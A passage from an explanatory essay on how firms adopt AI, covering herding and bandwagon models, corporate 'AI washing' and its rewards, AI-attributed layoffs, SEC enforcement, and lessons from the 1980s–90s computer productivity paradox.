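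firm's assessment = its own profit estimate + ambiguity × number of adopters so far

and the firm adopts if the assessment is above zero. Ambiguity is how hard it is to know what the innovation is worth. The harder it is, the more a firm goes by what others have done.

Ten hypothetical firms are considering an innovation. The most optimistic expects to gain £100 from it, the next expects to lose £100, the next £300, and so on down to a loss of £1,700. Because the innovation's value is ambiguous, each firm raises its assessment by £200 for every other firm that has adopted. The first firm adopts on its own estimate, and the extra £200 is enough to persuade the second. Two adoptions add £400, which persuades the third, and after ten rounds all ten firms have adopted, although nine of them expected to lose money by their own estimates. If the second firm had expected to lose £250 instead of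 £100, the first adoption would not have persuaded it or any other firm. The bandwagon would have stopped at 10% adoption instead of reaching 100%, although the average estimate would have been only £15 lower.

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson ran simulations with 20 firms that, on average, expected to lose money from adopting an innovation. When the firms' estimates were close together, almost none adopted. When they were more spread out, a few optimists adopted and many others followed. When they were very spread out, bandwagons tended to stall because the next firm was too pessimistic to be persuaded by the last few adoptions. Bandwagons occurred even when firms received news of earlier adopters' losses, because in this model ambiguity also leads firms to give such news less weight.

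Firms that look at results can also go wrong by looking only at those of successful firms. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) models firms that respond to disappointing performance by copying their most successful peers. In the model, this copying produces waves of adoption even when the innovation is worthless.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms use a tool that does nothing, and that profits depend entirely on luck. On average, four of the 20 most profitable firms will use the tool, and so will four of the 20 least profitable. Magazines seldom profile the least profitable firms, but a magazine that profiles the four profitable users will report, accurately, that some of the most profitable firms use the tool. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen et al., 2020) likewise finds conditions under which copying common practices tends to spread bad ones.

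The managers in this example are trying to learn from real cases. Their mistake is not comparing those cases with firms that used the tool and did badly, or with firms that succeeded without it.

### What a curve's acceleration can show

The details of an adoption curve may still hold some information. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compares contagion, social influence and social learning, and argues that each leaves its own "footprint" on the curve, even when adopters differ from one another. The footprints lie in how adoption speeds up and slows down. In simple versions of the three models they look like this:

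| Process | A firm adopts when | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | it comes into contact with the innovation through earlier adopters | speeds up early, then slows from the halfway point at the latest |
| Social influence | enough other firms have adopted | speeds up wherever many firms are close to being persuaded, even above half |
| Social learning | earlier adopters' results have convinced it | slows at first, then speeds up as results build up |

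The early slowdown under social learning occurs because the first adopters are optimistic firms that don't wait to see anyone's results. Once most of these firms have adopted, growth slows until their experience persuades others.

Social influence and social learning also have different effects when adoption stalls. Suppose adoption stays at 10% for two years. Under social influence, the stall should last, because the number of adopters hasn't changed and the other 90% have no new reason to adopt. Under social learning, adoption can start to rise again if the adopters' results from those two years are good.

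Seeing these patterns requires frequent surveys that start when hardly any firms have adopted, use the same question throughout and record firms that stop. Such data are rare. Switching to a broader question, as the US Census Bureau did, can make adoption appear to accelerate when actual use hasn't changed. Acceleration is also hard to measure because it is the difference between two changes, so it needs at least three readings. If each reading has a standard error of half a percentage point, the error in the acceleration is about 1.2 points, which is larger than the acceleration is likely to be from one month to the next.

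Even a clear footprint of social influence would be evidence only about why firms adopted, since imitators like Ormond can gain too.

### The reflection problem

Firms in the same industry often adopt a product at about the same time. They may be influencing each other, or they may be acting alike because they are similar firms facing the same new product. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. Similarly, someone who sees a person and their reflection move together cannot tell which one causes the other to move without knowing how mirrors work.

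A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let *R* be the adoption rate in an industry, *k* the rate there would be if firms ignored each other, and *b* the strength of their influence on each other, so that a 10-point rise in the industry's rate makes each firm 10 × *b* points more likely to adopt. Then

*R* = *k* + *b* × *R*, which gives *R* = *k* / (1 − *b*)

Suppose that *R* is 60%. That could happen if *k* were 60% and firms had no influence on each other, or if *k* were 30% and *b* were 0.5, so we cannot work out both *k* and *b* from *R* alone. But if a price rise cut *k* by 10 points, adoption would fall to 50% in the first case and 40% in the second, because in the second each firm that gave up AI would weaken the others' reasons for keeping it.

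Surveying more firms in the same industry would measure the 60% more precisely, but it would not show whether the firms influenced each other. Timing does not show this either. If twelve accountancy practices start to use AI in the same month, they may be copying each other, or the supplier of their bookkeeping software may have added an AI feature that month. To detect influence, a researcher needs to find something that changed the reasons to adopt for only some firms, and then check whether the others followed.

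### When the product keeps improving

The models described so far mostly assume that the innovation doesn't change. That assumption suits quality circles, but a firm that adopts AI late may be responding to a better product rather than to its rivals.

In the ten-firm bandwagon, firms adopted one per round, from the most optimistic to the least. Adoption follows the same order and timing if ambiguity is zero, so that firms ignore each other, and the product improves by 0.2 per round. In the second round, the firm that had expected to lose 0.1 expects to gain 0.1, and adopts. One more firm adopts each round until all ten have, but unlike in the bandwagon, each firm expects a gain when it buys. If the product stopped improving after the fifth round, adoption would stop at five firms, whereas the bandwagon would continue to ten.

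The possibility that a product has improved can break a cascade of rejection, but it strengthens a cascade of adoption by giving firms another reason to adopt. Suppose that firms are in a cascade of rejection, and the product they are rejecting has a 37% chance of being useful. If the next firm thinks there is even a 6% chance that a new version has made a useless product useful, a favourable trial is enough for it to adopt, and the cascade breaks. We should therefore expect firms to reconsider decisions to reject AI more readily than decisions to buy it. Adoption would tend to rise for that reason alone, though the product would also be more likely to be useful.

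A manager's reputation also becomes harder to test. In the herding models, employers eventually learn whether an investment paid off. But if an AI project from 2024 failed, the manager can say the idea was right and the tools were not yet good enough, and perhaps no one can show otherwise. A firm that copies another's success may also be buying a different version of the tool from the one that succeeded.

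Product improvements can also make Young's footprints harder to identify. If 70% of firms have already adopted AI, the release of a much better model might lead many of the rest to adopt at once, and the curve would bend upwards as it does under social influence. AI companies release new models several times a year, so an adoption curve for AI could contain many such bends. To interpret them, a researcher would need dated records of the products' capabilities and prices as well as the number of firms using them.

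## The rewards for appearing to adopt

In the herding models, managers copy others to avoid looking incompetent. A manager may also gain from looking up to date, through praise or a bigger bonus, even if the company gains nothing. To find out whether such rewards exist, researchers compare what the public hears about a company with what it has done, then check who benefited.

### Praise and pay without profit

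Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, studied 100 of the largest US industrial companies in the mid-1990s, when quality programmes, self-managing teams and "empowerment" (giving employees more say in decisions) were popular. They counted the newspaper and magazine articles that mentioned both a company and one of these techniques, and adjusted the count for the company's size. They also measured these articles as a share of all press coverage of the company, which a publicity department would find harder to inflate.

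Press coverage cannot show whether a company has changed how it works, so Staw and Epstein also used data from two other researchers, Easton and Jarrell. Easton, a former senior examiner for a national quality award, had interviewed managers at 176 companies that seemed to have total quality programmes. Easton and Jarrell judged the efforts of 53 of them inadequate, so nearly a third were known for total quality but did little of it. Of Staw and Epstein's 100 companies, 36 had a programme that Easton and Jarrell judged adequate.

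Companies that the press linked to the techniques were no more profitable than others. By one measure they did slightly worse the following year, and over three to five years there was no clear effect. The 36 companies with genuine quality programmes did no better.

Yet the executives, directors and analysts who answered *Fortune* magazine's yearly reputation survey admired these companies more and rated them more innovative and better managed. Between 1991 and 1995, companies with a genuine programme gained about 0.35 points in reputation relative to companies of similar size, performance and earlier reputation. That is a moderate gain, since the average score was 6.7 and most companies scored within a point of it. Press mentions were associated with a further gain. Ratings of financial soundness and use of assets did not improve, so respondents gave higher ratings mainly for qualities that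 are hard to check.

Chief executives gained too. Their salaries and bonuses were higher at companies that the press linked to the techniques, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for the company's size and performance. Long-term pay such as share options showed no such effect, perhaps because it usually depends on results. Boards might have been rewarding chief executives for improving the company's image, but pay rose with press mentions even among companies with equal reputations. It seems more likely that directors took a popular technique as a sign of a good chief executive. (An ambitious chief executive may also court journalists and bargain hard over pay, which would produce some of the same pattern.)

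The techniques may have been useful even though they did not raise profits. Staw and Epstein cite a book by Robert Cole, who credits quality programmes with unmistakably improving American products. If most manufacturers improved at once, none would earn more than its rivals, and customers would get the benefit. AI could have the same effect, and comparing the profits of companies that use it would then understate its value to the economy.

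### Fashionable software that paid off later

Ping Wang applied the same approach to the 109 large companies and eight fashionable information technologies mentioned earlier, including e-commerce and data warehouses. The companies reported each year how much they planned to spend on each technology, so Wang could compare press mentions with budgets.

Wang explains in MIT Sloan Management Review that publicity alone brought rewards. When the number of articles naming a company together with a technology that was becoming fashionable rose by 1%, the company's reputation score rose by 0.52% the next year, and its chief executive's salary and bonus by about 0.27%. A chief executive earning $2 million in salary and bonus could expect about $108,000 more if the number of these articles rose by 20%. Reputation improved even at companies that had not invested in the technology. The number of articles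 was unrelated to later performance.

Spending brought rewards as well. For every $1 million a company invested in fashionable technologies, its reputation rose by 0.66 points on a ten-point scale, and its chief executive typically received about $45,000 more the next year, regardless of how the company performed. The reputation figure can hold only for small sums, since at that rate $15 million would lift a company from the bottom of the scale to past the top. Companies that invested more than their peers performed worse the next year but better by the third, so chief executives received the extra pay while their companies were still suffering from the disruption.

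A technology can therefore be fashionable and still bring benefits later. Most of the eight technologies became an ordinary part of how the companies worked. In the first year, though, an observer would have seen excited articles, better-paid chief executives and falling returns, and could reasonably have called the technologies a fad. Quality programmes would have looked much the same at first, but Staw and Epstein found no later gain. If managers profit from appearing to adopt a technology, they have a reason to adopt it even if it is useless, but that doesn't show that it is useless.

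The third-year gain may not come entirely from the technology, because well-run companies may have invested more in new software and also improved for other reasons. The gain is also an average across eight technologies, some of which may never have improved performance. Still, both studies covered large American companies and measured performance by returns on sales, assets and equity, so the contrast between software and quality programmes is at least suggestive.

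Wang also found that companies gained no reputation from technologies whose press coverage had already peaked. If the same is true of AI, a chief executive who wants the credit has to act while it is in the news, which may be before anyone knows how to use it well.

### Tailoring early and conforming late

Early and late adopters of the same programme can also gain different things from it. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied total quality management at more than 2,700 US hospitals in *Customization Or Conformity?*. Early adopters sought efficiency by tailoring the programme to their own needs. Later adopters took up the standard version and gained legitimacy, as measured by a national accreditation body's ratings.

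A hospital that adopts early might notice that most of its medication errors happen at shift changes, and build its quality programme around handovers. A later adopter might copy another hospital's committees and training courses. An inspector would recognise these, but they may have little to do with the later adopter's own errors. Both hospitals would count as adopters in a survey of which hospitals have a quality programme.

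If AI follows this pattern, the share of adoption that is useful will fall as adoption spreads, and a forecaster who applies the early adopters' gains to everyone will overestimate the total. However, late adopters also get a better product, which may offset that decline.

Hospitals are also an unusual case. Staw and Epstein point out that hospitals need accreditation, so they have little choice about following accepted practice. Most companies using AI face no requirement that strict. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, returned to quality programmes in US hospitals and argued that economic and social considerations interact in decisions to adopt. It is therefore too simple to assume that early adopters want efficiency and late adopters want approval.

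### Talking about AI and hiring for it

A higher share price is another possible reward for managers of listed companies. It gives them a reason for AI washing, which means exaggerating or inventing a firm's use of AI or investment in it. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) looked for signs of this at 721 listed US companies outside the technology industry, using data from 2016 to mid-2024.

Li measured companies' talk about AI using managers' prepared remarks from earnings calls, in which companies present their quarterly results to investors. An algorithm found the 100 terms used most similarly to "AI" in each year. Li then ran the passages containing those terms through ChatGPT and kept only those about a company's current, in-house AI investment that required skilled staff. To measure action, Li used résumé data to calculate the share of each company's jobs with AI terms in their descriptions.

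Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, but large, well-funded companies tend to do more of both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, an increase in talk did not predict more AI staff over the following two years. Talk predicted hiring before 2019, but the relationship was much weaker afterward. AI staffing, unlike talk, was associated with more AI patents later, which suggests the staff were doing real AI work.

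Investors rewarded AI talk at first. On a later conference poster, also titled *AI Washing*, Li reports that when a company's AI talk was one standard deviation higher, its shares gained an extra 0.2% over the three days around its results, or $20 million for a company worth $10 billion. AI staffing brought no immediate gain. Within a year, the gain from talk had turned into a 1.9% loss, while one standard deviation more AI staff was associated with a 9.3% gain. In the 2025 paper, the later penalty falls only on companies that talked without hiring, so it is unclear whether investors also punish talk backed by hiring.

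Some of the talk looks opportunistic. After the release of ChatGPT, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk much more than companies whose chief executives had the least to gain. They did not increase their AI staff to match. Companies also talked more about AI in earnings calls within a week of an upcoming sale of new shares. A company might sell shares because it plans to invest in AI, but Li found no accompanying rise in AI staff. (The incentive can reach further down the company too, since employees whose managers reward AI use may inflate their usage.)

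One objection is that a company can use AI without hiring anyone to build it. Harrow, the freight broker, gained from a tool it bought from a supplier, and its clerks' résumés probably don't mention AI. Li's method partly allows for this by leaving out passages in which a company describes outsourcing its AI or working on it with a partner. But if Harrow's director told investors only that the firm was investing in AI and training its clerks to use it, Li's data could show talk without action. The weaker relationship after 2019 may reflect more empty talk or, in part, a shift from building AI to renting it.

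Li's results are therefore better evidence about companies that say they are developing AI than about companies that use it. They also cover only the period up to mid-2024, before suppliers released much of the AI that companies use now.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, extended the test to listed Chinese companies and to mid-2025. Their measure of action combined patents, the value of AI-related intangible assets and the pay of key technical staff, instead of hiring. They measured exaggeration in annual reports and presentation slides. AI rhetoric again did not predict later action, and shares in companies with high levels of rhetoric rose for some months before falling. This makes it less likely that Li's result depends on résumés or on American investors. But Wen and Guo's measure can also miss a company that pays a monthly subscription for AI, because the company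 may have no related patents, intangible assets or specialist staff.

### Scoring companies' annual filings

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the annual filings that large listed US companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because these can describe AI that a company bought as well as AI that it built. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements in these filings, so Yu and colleagues hoped to find less hype there than elsewhere.

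They collected the paragraphs about AI from the filings of 510 companies between 2016 and 2025. GPT-5-mini, a language model, then scored each company from 1 to 5 for each year.

| Score | What the filing has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use of AI, though it may mention AI as a risk or something competitors do | Everest, an insurer, expects new rules on AI to raise its costs |
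| 2 | Early exploration or preparation | Best Buy trains shop staff in AI so they can help customers |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes | Fiserv uses AI in customer service and against fraud |
| 4 | Full use in production, with explicit financial expectations | FedEx expects AI to make its operations more efficient |
| 5 | AI at the core of the company's strategy and financial performance | Meta uses AI to rank posts, target advertising and develop products |

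In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies. The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 is far below the 78% of US firms that told Yotzov and colleagues they used AI to some extent, as we would expect if most adopters use it lightly.

Outside the technology sector, profit margins followed a J-curve as scores rose. Compared with when they scored 1, companies had margins 2.7 percentage points lower at a score of 3 and 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. The dip is no longer statistically significant once Yu and colleagues account for conditions in each sector each year. The rise remains significant, but only 19 non-technology companies reached the top score, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 21 points.

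The size of the rise is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. The average margin in the data was about 12%, so a gain of 12.6 points would mean that AI roughly doubled a typical company's profits. It seems more likely that thriving companies also invested heavily in AI, or that the companies with the most to gain from AI went furthest in adopting it. Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference.

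They found no gain in revenue per employee. Outside the technology sector, it was about 4% lower when companies scored 2 or 3 than when the same companies scored 1, and there was no clear difference at higher scores. Margins can rise without revenue per employee rising. Suppose a company with 400 employees and £100 million in sales uses AI to replace an outside agency that cost £5 million a year. Its margin rises by five points (ignoring tax), but its revenue per employee stays at £250,000. If AI had let the companies studied sell much more with the same staff, however, their revenue per employee should have risen.

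The scores have weaknesses. Legal liability discourages false statements, but it doesn't require a company to describe every use of AI, and cautious lawyers may remove a true claim that would be hard to defend. Apple scored 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, although it sells phones with AI features. The scores can also change implausibly. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, scored 5 in 2023, 3 in 2024 and 5 again in 2025, though its wording probably changed more than its use of AI.

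The scale also gives credit for emphasis. To score 4, a company has to connect AI with financial results, and FedEx did so with a general statement about opportunities to improve efficiency. Velmar, the food manufacturer with 2,000 mostly idle licences, could write a similar sentence without lying. Yu and colleagues checked their scores against other data and found that companies in high-scoring industries also reported more AI use to the Census Bureau and bought more AI products through the payment company Ramp. That is good evidence that the scores rank industries correctly, but it can't show whether they distinguish a company like Harrow from one like Velmar in the same industry.

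### What regulators can punish

Regulators have acted against some AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000, over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had said its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders. According to the SEC, most orders still needed human help. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors, alleging that workers overseas manually completed purchases that AI was supposed to handle.

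The most recent developments are warnings. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their own use of AI properly. SEC staff have issued guidance on the subject, and an advisory committee has made a proposal, but neither is a rule.

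It is too early to tell whether more cases will follow. SEC enforcement actions of all kinds continued to decline, falling to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's enforcement leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases, and they want staff to do more.

Stricter enforcement would make company statements more truthful, but it would not remove the rewards for appearing to adopt. The SEC can act against a company that falsely claims to have an AI system, but it has little reason to act against Velmar, which did buy its licences. Moving into a fashionable business isn't necessarily fraud either. Investors who bought shares in Allbirds knew it had been selling shoes, and Yu and colleagues mention that the shares rose by more than 600% after the company announced that it would rebrand as "NewBird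 AI".

### Layoffs attributed to AI

A company can also appear to have adopted AI by blaming it for job cuts. Investors see job cuts as a sign of trouble if managers blame weak sales, but the same cuts suggest a modern company with falling costs if managers say that AI can now do the work. Managers therefore have a reason to mention AI whether or not it played a part, although that alone doesn't show that any particular company's explanation is false.

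Yu and colleagues list about 30,000 job cuts at Oracle in the first quarter of 2026, 16,000 at Amazon, 11,000 at Dell, 4,000 at Block and more than 2,000 at Meta. They report that almost all of these companies gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason. Yet they found no large-scale fall in employment across the companies in their study. Outside the technology sector, companies employed about 20% more people when they scored 5 than when they scored 1, and 2% to 6% fewer when they scored 2 to 4.

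This is weak evidence against the companies' explanations. The employment data stop in 2025, before the cuts. Even with later data, the cuts might not show up in the total, because they come to about 63,000 jobs, or about 0.2% of the roughly 28 million people S&P 500 companies employ. A company may also cut some jobs because of AI and hire as many people for others, which would leave its total unchanged.

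"AI-related restructuring" is also vague. It could mean that software now does what the departing employees did, which would be evidence of useful adoption. It could also mean that the company expects AI to do the work later, or that it needs the money for data centres. Amazon planned to invest around $200 billion in 2026 and Meta between $115 billion and $135 billion, much of it for AI. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres is restructuring because of AI, but it has not necessarily become more productive.

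Managers do not always attribute job cuts to AI, even though that explanation is flattering. When Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason was the company's culture and that AI was not really driving the cuts yet.

To find out whether AI has replaced the employees, a researcher would need to track what happened to their work. If a company closes a support team of 500 and its customers still get correct answers just as quickly a year later, AI may well have taken over the work. But it probably has not if the company has meanwhile hired 400 contractors to answer the same questions.

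## What the computer productivity paradox showed

In the 1980s, American companies spent heavily on computers while productivity growth stayed low, and economists argued for more than a decade about whether the companies were wasting their money. That argument is a close precedent for the one about AI, and we know some of how it turned out.

In a book review, *We'd better watch out* (1987), the economist Robert Solow noted that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, during what everyone felt was a technological revolution. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. Economists now call this the Solow paradox.

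### The case against computers

US labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.1% a year afterwards, according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998). Meanwhile, in a sample cited by The New York Review of Books, the share of businesses investing in computers rose from about 40% in 1977 to more than 80% some years later, so anyone who judged computers by their adoption rate would have called them a success.

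Many things could have slowed productivity growth, so researchers looked for the effect of computers more directly. Brynjolfsson (1993) reviewed their findings in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*. Stephen Roach compared production workers with office workers, who were getting much more computer equipment than before. Between the mid-1970s and 1986, output per production worker rose by 16.9%, while output per office worker fell by 6.6%.

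Roach's comparison is weaker evidence against computers than it looks, because a firm can become more productive by employing more office workers. Suppose a haulage firm with ten drivers and two clerks delivers 600 loads a month. It buys scheduling software, hires a third clerk to run it, and can then deliver the same loads with eight drivers. Output per employee rises from 50 loads to about 55, but output per clerk falls from 300 to 200, which would count against the computers under Roach's method.

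Two other studies estimated what computers added to output. Gary Loveman examined 60 business units and found that computers added roughly nothing over five years. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt studied all of US manufacturing and estimated that each extra dollar spent on information technology (IT) brought in only about 80 cents of value, which suggested that manufacturers had bought too much of it.

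However, researchers who reused Loveman's data found that computers improved three of five intermediate results, which included stock turnover and product quality, though usually by too little to affect profits or market share. A study of 138 medical supply wholesalers found no significant effect on average, but the heaviest users of computers performed either very well or very badly. An average near zero can therefore include large gains at some firms and large losses at others.

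### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations into four groups: mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement.

Mismeasurement means that computers bring benefits the statistics miss. A clothing company that uses computers to offer more colours and sizes may please its customers, but its cost per shirt goes up, so it looks less productive. Cash machines can even lower measured productivity in banking, because customers write fewer cheques. Brynjolfsson suspected that measurement problems explained most of the paradox. Triplett doubted it, because the errors could explain the slowdown only if they had grown after 1973 or if the badly measured industries had expanded a great deal. Services did expand, but not by enough, and the slowdown was sudden.

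Benefits may also lag behind costs, because firms and their staff need time to learn. One study that Brynjolfsson cites found that the strongest effects on organisations came two to three years after the investment. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electrification of factories and expected a longer wait.

Redistribution means that a firm gains from computers at the expense of other firms. If a soap company uses a customer database to win buyers from a rival, its sales rise, but the country doesn't produce any more soap.

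The last explanation, mismanagement, is that computers are unprofitable even for the firms that buy them. Managers may buy them to make their own lives easier, or because they rely on rules of thumb from before computers existed. Brynjolfsson mentions a review that found surprisingly little formal analysis in major companies' justifications for their IT investments. Following fashion is a form of mismanagement when the firm gains nothing from what it buys, as at Velmar, the food manufacturer with the idle licences. Triplett cites a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their IT projects before completion. That is a lot of waste, although the finished projects may have paid for the abandoned ones.

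The four explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | Do firms that invest in computers gain? | Does the country produce more? |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Yes, at least where customers pay for the improvements | Yes, but statistics miss some of it |
| Lags | Yes, after some years | Yes, after some years |
| Redistribution | Yes | No |
| Mismanagement | No | No |

### Why national figures could not settle it

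National productivity figures were of little help in choosing between these explanations, because computers were still a small part of the economy. Brynjolfsson showed this with a rough calculation. The country's stock of IT was worth about 10% of gross national product (GNP), a measure of national output. If it earned a return of 20% a year, then

gain in output = 10% × 20% = 2%

The country had taken about 30 years to build up that stock, so computers had added an average of 2% / 30, or less than 0.1 percentage points, to growth each year. That was too small to distinguish from everything else that affects an economy.

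The same is true for a wide range of returns. A return of −20% on computers would have lowered growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year, and a return of 40% would have raised it by about 0.13. Effects this small would not be visible in national statistics, so the statistics could not show whether computers were a terrible investment or an excellent one.

Other economists got somewhat larger estimates from growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of each input by its share of total costs. If computers make up 1% of costs and computing power grows by 25% a year, they contribute 0.25 percentage points to annual growth. Triplett reviews estimates of around 0.2 points a year, or 0.3 to 0.4 if computers earned unusually high returns. Even these are much smaller than the slowdown of 1.8 points.

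By the 1990s most businesses in the sample had invested in computers, yet computers made up only about 2% of the nation's capital. How widespread a technology appears therefore depends on whether one counts the businesses that have invested in it or measures its share of total capital.

AI may be in a similar position. The executives' answers in the four-country survey imply an average productivity gain of about 0.3% over three years, or 0.1 percentage points a year. If that is right, the gain is probably too small to see in national figures, and its absence from them is not evidence against it.

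This calculation shows only that the national figures were the wrong place to look for the effect of computers. It is not evidence that computers were useful, because Brynjolfsson assumed the 20% return. He also predicted that, if computers were productive, their effect should soon start to show in national output, because the stock of IT was growing so fast.

### What larger samples of firms showed

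To find out whether computers paid, researchers needed data on many individual firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1994), in *Computers and Economic Growth*, used surveys of 367 large American firms between 1988 and 1992. They estimated an equation of roughly this form:

log(output) = *b*₁ × log(computers) + *b*₂ × log(other capital) + *b*₃ × log(computer staff) + *b*₄ × log(other labour) + industry and year effects

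The coefficient *b*₁ is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more computer capital and the same amount of everything else. For manufacturers it was about 0.034, so a firm with 10% more computer capital produced about 0.3% more. That increase was large given that computers were less than 2% of the firms' capital. An extra dollar of computers was associated with nearly ten times as much additional output as an extra dollar of other capital. Computers also cost about four times as much to own, mainly because they lose value quickly, but the additional output more than covered the difference.

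This result does not necessarily contradict Loveman's, which came from far fewer observations, dating from around 1980. Computers may have become more useful by 1990, or firms may have learnt to use them. Computers were also such a small input that their effect is hard to detect in a sample of 60.

*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) then examined how the effect changed over time, using data on 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994. It compared growth in each firm's computer stock with growth in its productivity, first over single years and then over longer periods. Over one year, the gain was about what a normal investment would produce. Over five to seven years, it was up to five times larger.

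Suppose a wholesaler buys computers in 1988, then spends four years reorganising its warehouses around them. A one-year comparison captures only what the computers do in the old warehouses, but a comparison of 1987 with 1994 also captures the effect of the reorganisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitt similarly think computers raised productivity so much in the long run because firms had also made large investments in new ways of working, which the data did not record.

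The rise over time is less certain than the finding that computers paid off. In a draft of the study from 2000, which used about 600 firms, the basic elasticity was 0.010 over one year, almost zero over three years and 0.028 over seven. The seven-year estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 0.015 from only 488 observations. Errors in the data could also produce a rise. Miscounting a firm's computers by a few per cent can exceed one year's growth but matters much less over seven years, so short comparisons would understate the effect even if computers paid off immediately. Brynjolfsson and Hitt point out that the true effect would then be at least as large as the long-run estimate, so this objection weakens the evidence for a delay but not the evidence that computers were useful.

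### Computers and reorganised work

Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a case in *Beyond Computation* that shows why the reorganisation might matter. A medical products manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, bought computer-controlled equipment that could switch quickly between products, so that it could make a greater variety of them. But the workers had learnt on the old machines to stay productive by avoiding stops for changeovers, and they kept doing this. They made the new machines work much like the old ones, and unfinished goods piled up.

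MacroMed eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a hand-picked group of young employees who did not know the old methods. Productivity improved so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in. A rival could have bought similar machines but would still have had to work out how to use them.

In research published in 2002, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for the same pattern across about 400 large firms. Firms with more IT also gave more authority to individual employees and teams, and employed more skilled people. According to *Beyond Computation*, firms in the top half for both IT and decentralisation were on average 5% more productive than firms that were above average in only one.

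Fashion could explain part of this. Some managers try every new idea, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledge, so computers and self-managing teams could turn up in the same firms even if neither helps the other. Business process re-engineering, which told managers to redesign their work around computers, was one of the major management fashions of the 1990s. But if managers had adopted both only because they were fashionable, we would not expect firms with both to be more productive than the rest, so the fashion for re-engineering may have contained a good idea.

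### Did computers make firms productive, or did productive firms buy computers?

Some of the relationship between computers and productivity could exist because successful firms have more money to spend on computers. Doms, Dunne and Troske found that factories using more advanced manufacturing technologies were more productive, but that they had commonly been more productive even before they installed the technologies. The same doubt applies to the link between AI use and productivity among British firms.

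Comparing each firm with itself over time helps separate the effect of computers from the fact that some firms were already productive. In their 1994 study, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that this reduced the elasticity of output with respect to computers only from 0.033 to 0.029. But the apparent benefit of employing computer staff fell by more than half, which suggests that much of it came from other differences between the firms.

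Comparing a firm with itself over time does not help if good firms are also improving faster. Suppose that productivity grows by 2% a year at well-run firms and 1% at others, that only the well-run firms buy many computers, and that the computers have no effect on productivity. After one year the gap between the two groups is one percentage point, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. After seven years it is about 7%. A researcher might conclude that computers take years to raise productivity.

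In their 2000 draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested for reverse causation. They first predicted each firm's computer spending from factors that its current success should not affect, such as how far it had already moved from mainframes to networked PCs. Over short periods, this raised the estimated benefit of computers, whereas we would expect it to fall if booming sales were driving the purchases. They admit that these predictors were far from ideal, and firms that networked their PCs early may also have been well run in other ways. They then looked at research and development, which ambitious firms also spend money on. Its estimated benefit did not grow over longer periods as that of computers did, so the pattern probably isn't just a general feature of growing firms. They concede that it would still be very hard to rule out some unknown quality that makes firms both grow faster and buy more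 computers.

The draft also kept only large firms with usable records for at least six of the eight years. A company that was ruined by a bad computer system in 1989 and sold the following year would be excluded. The estimates therefore describe firms that survived, and may be too high for the average computer buyer.

This evidence strongly suggests that computers were of some use to large firms, though the exact return remains uncertain. It counts against mismanagement as the main explanation for the paradox, but it cannot rule out redistribution, because a firm that takes customers from a rival also looks more productive in these data.

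### The revival after 1995

The gains that Brynjolfsson had said to look for arrived within a few years. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, found that US labour productivity grew by 2.4% a year between 1995 and 1998, about a percentage point faster than in the early 1990s. They divided the increase into three parts:

0.49 (more capital per hour worked) + 0.63 (faster TFP growth) − 0.12 (slower improvement in workers' skills) = 1.00

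Computer hardware contributed less than 0.1 percentage points a year to economic growth between 1959 and 1973. By the late 1990s it contributed 0.46, and software and communications equipment added another 0.30. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth to the use of IT and to more efficient production of computers. This result is more convincing because their earlier work with the same method had found only a modest effect through the early 1990s, so the method does not always give computers a large role.

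However, growth accounting has an important weakness as evidence of usefulness, because it assumes that every input earns a normal return. If a thousand firms bought computers and left them in their boxes, the method would still credit those computers with raising output, and would record an equal fall in TFP because output had not risen. A large contribution from IT therefore partly reflects how much firms spent on it, and we also have to look at TFP to judge whether they spent the money well.

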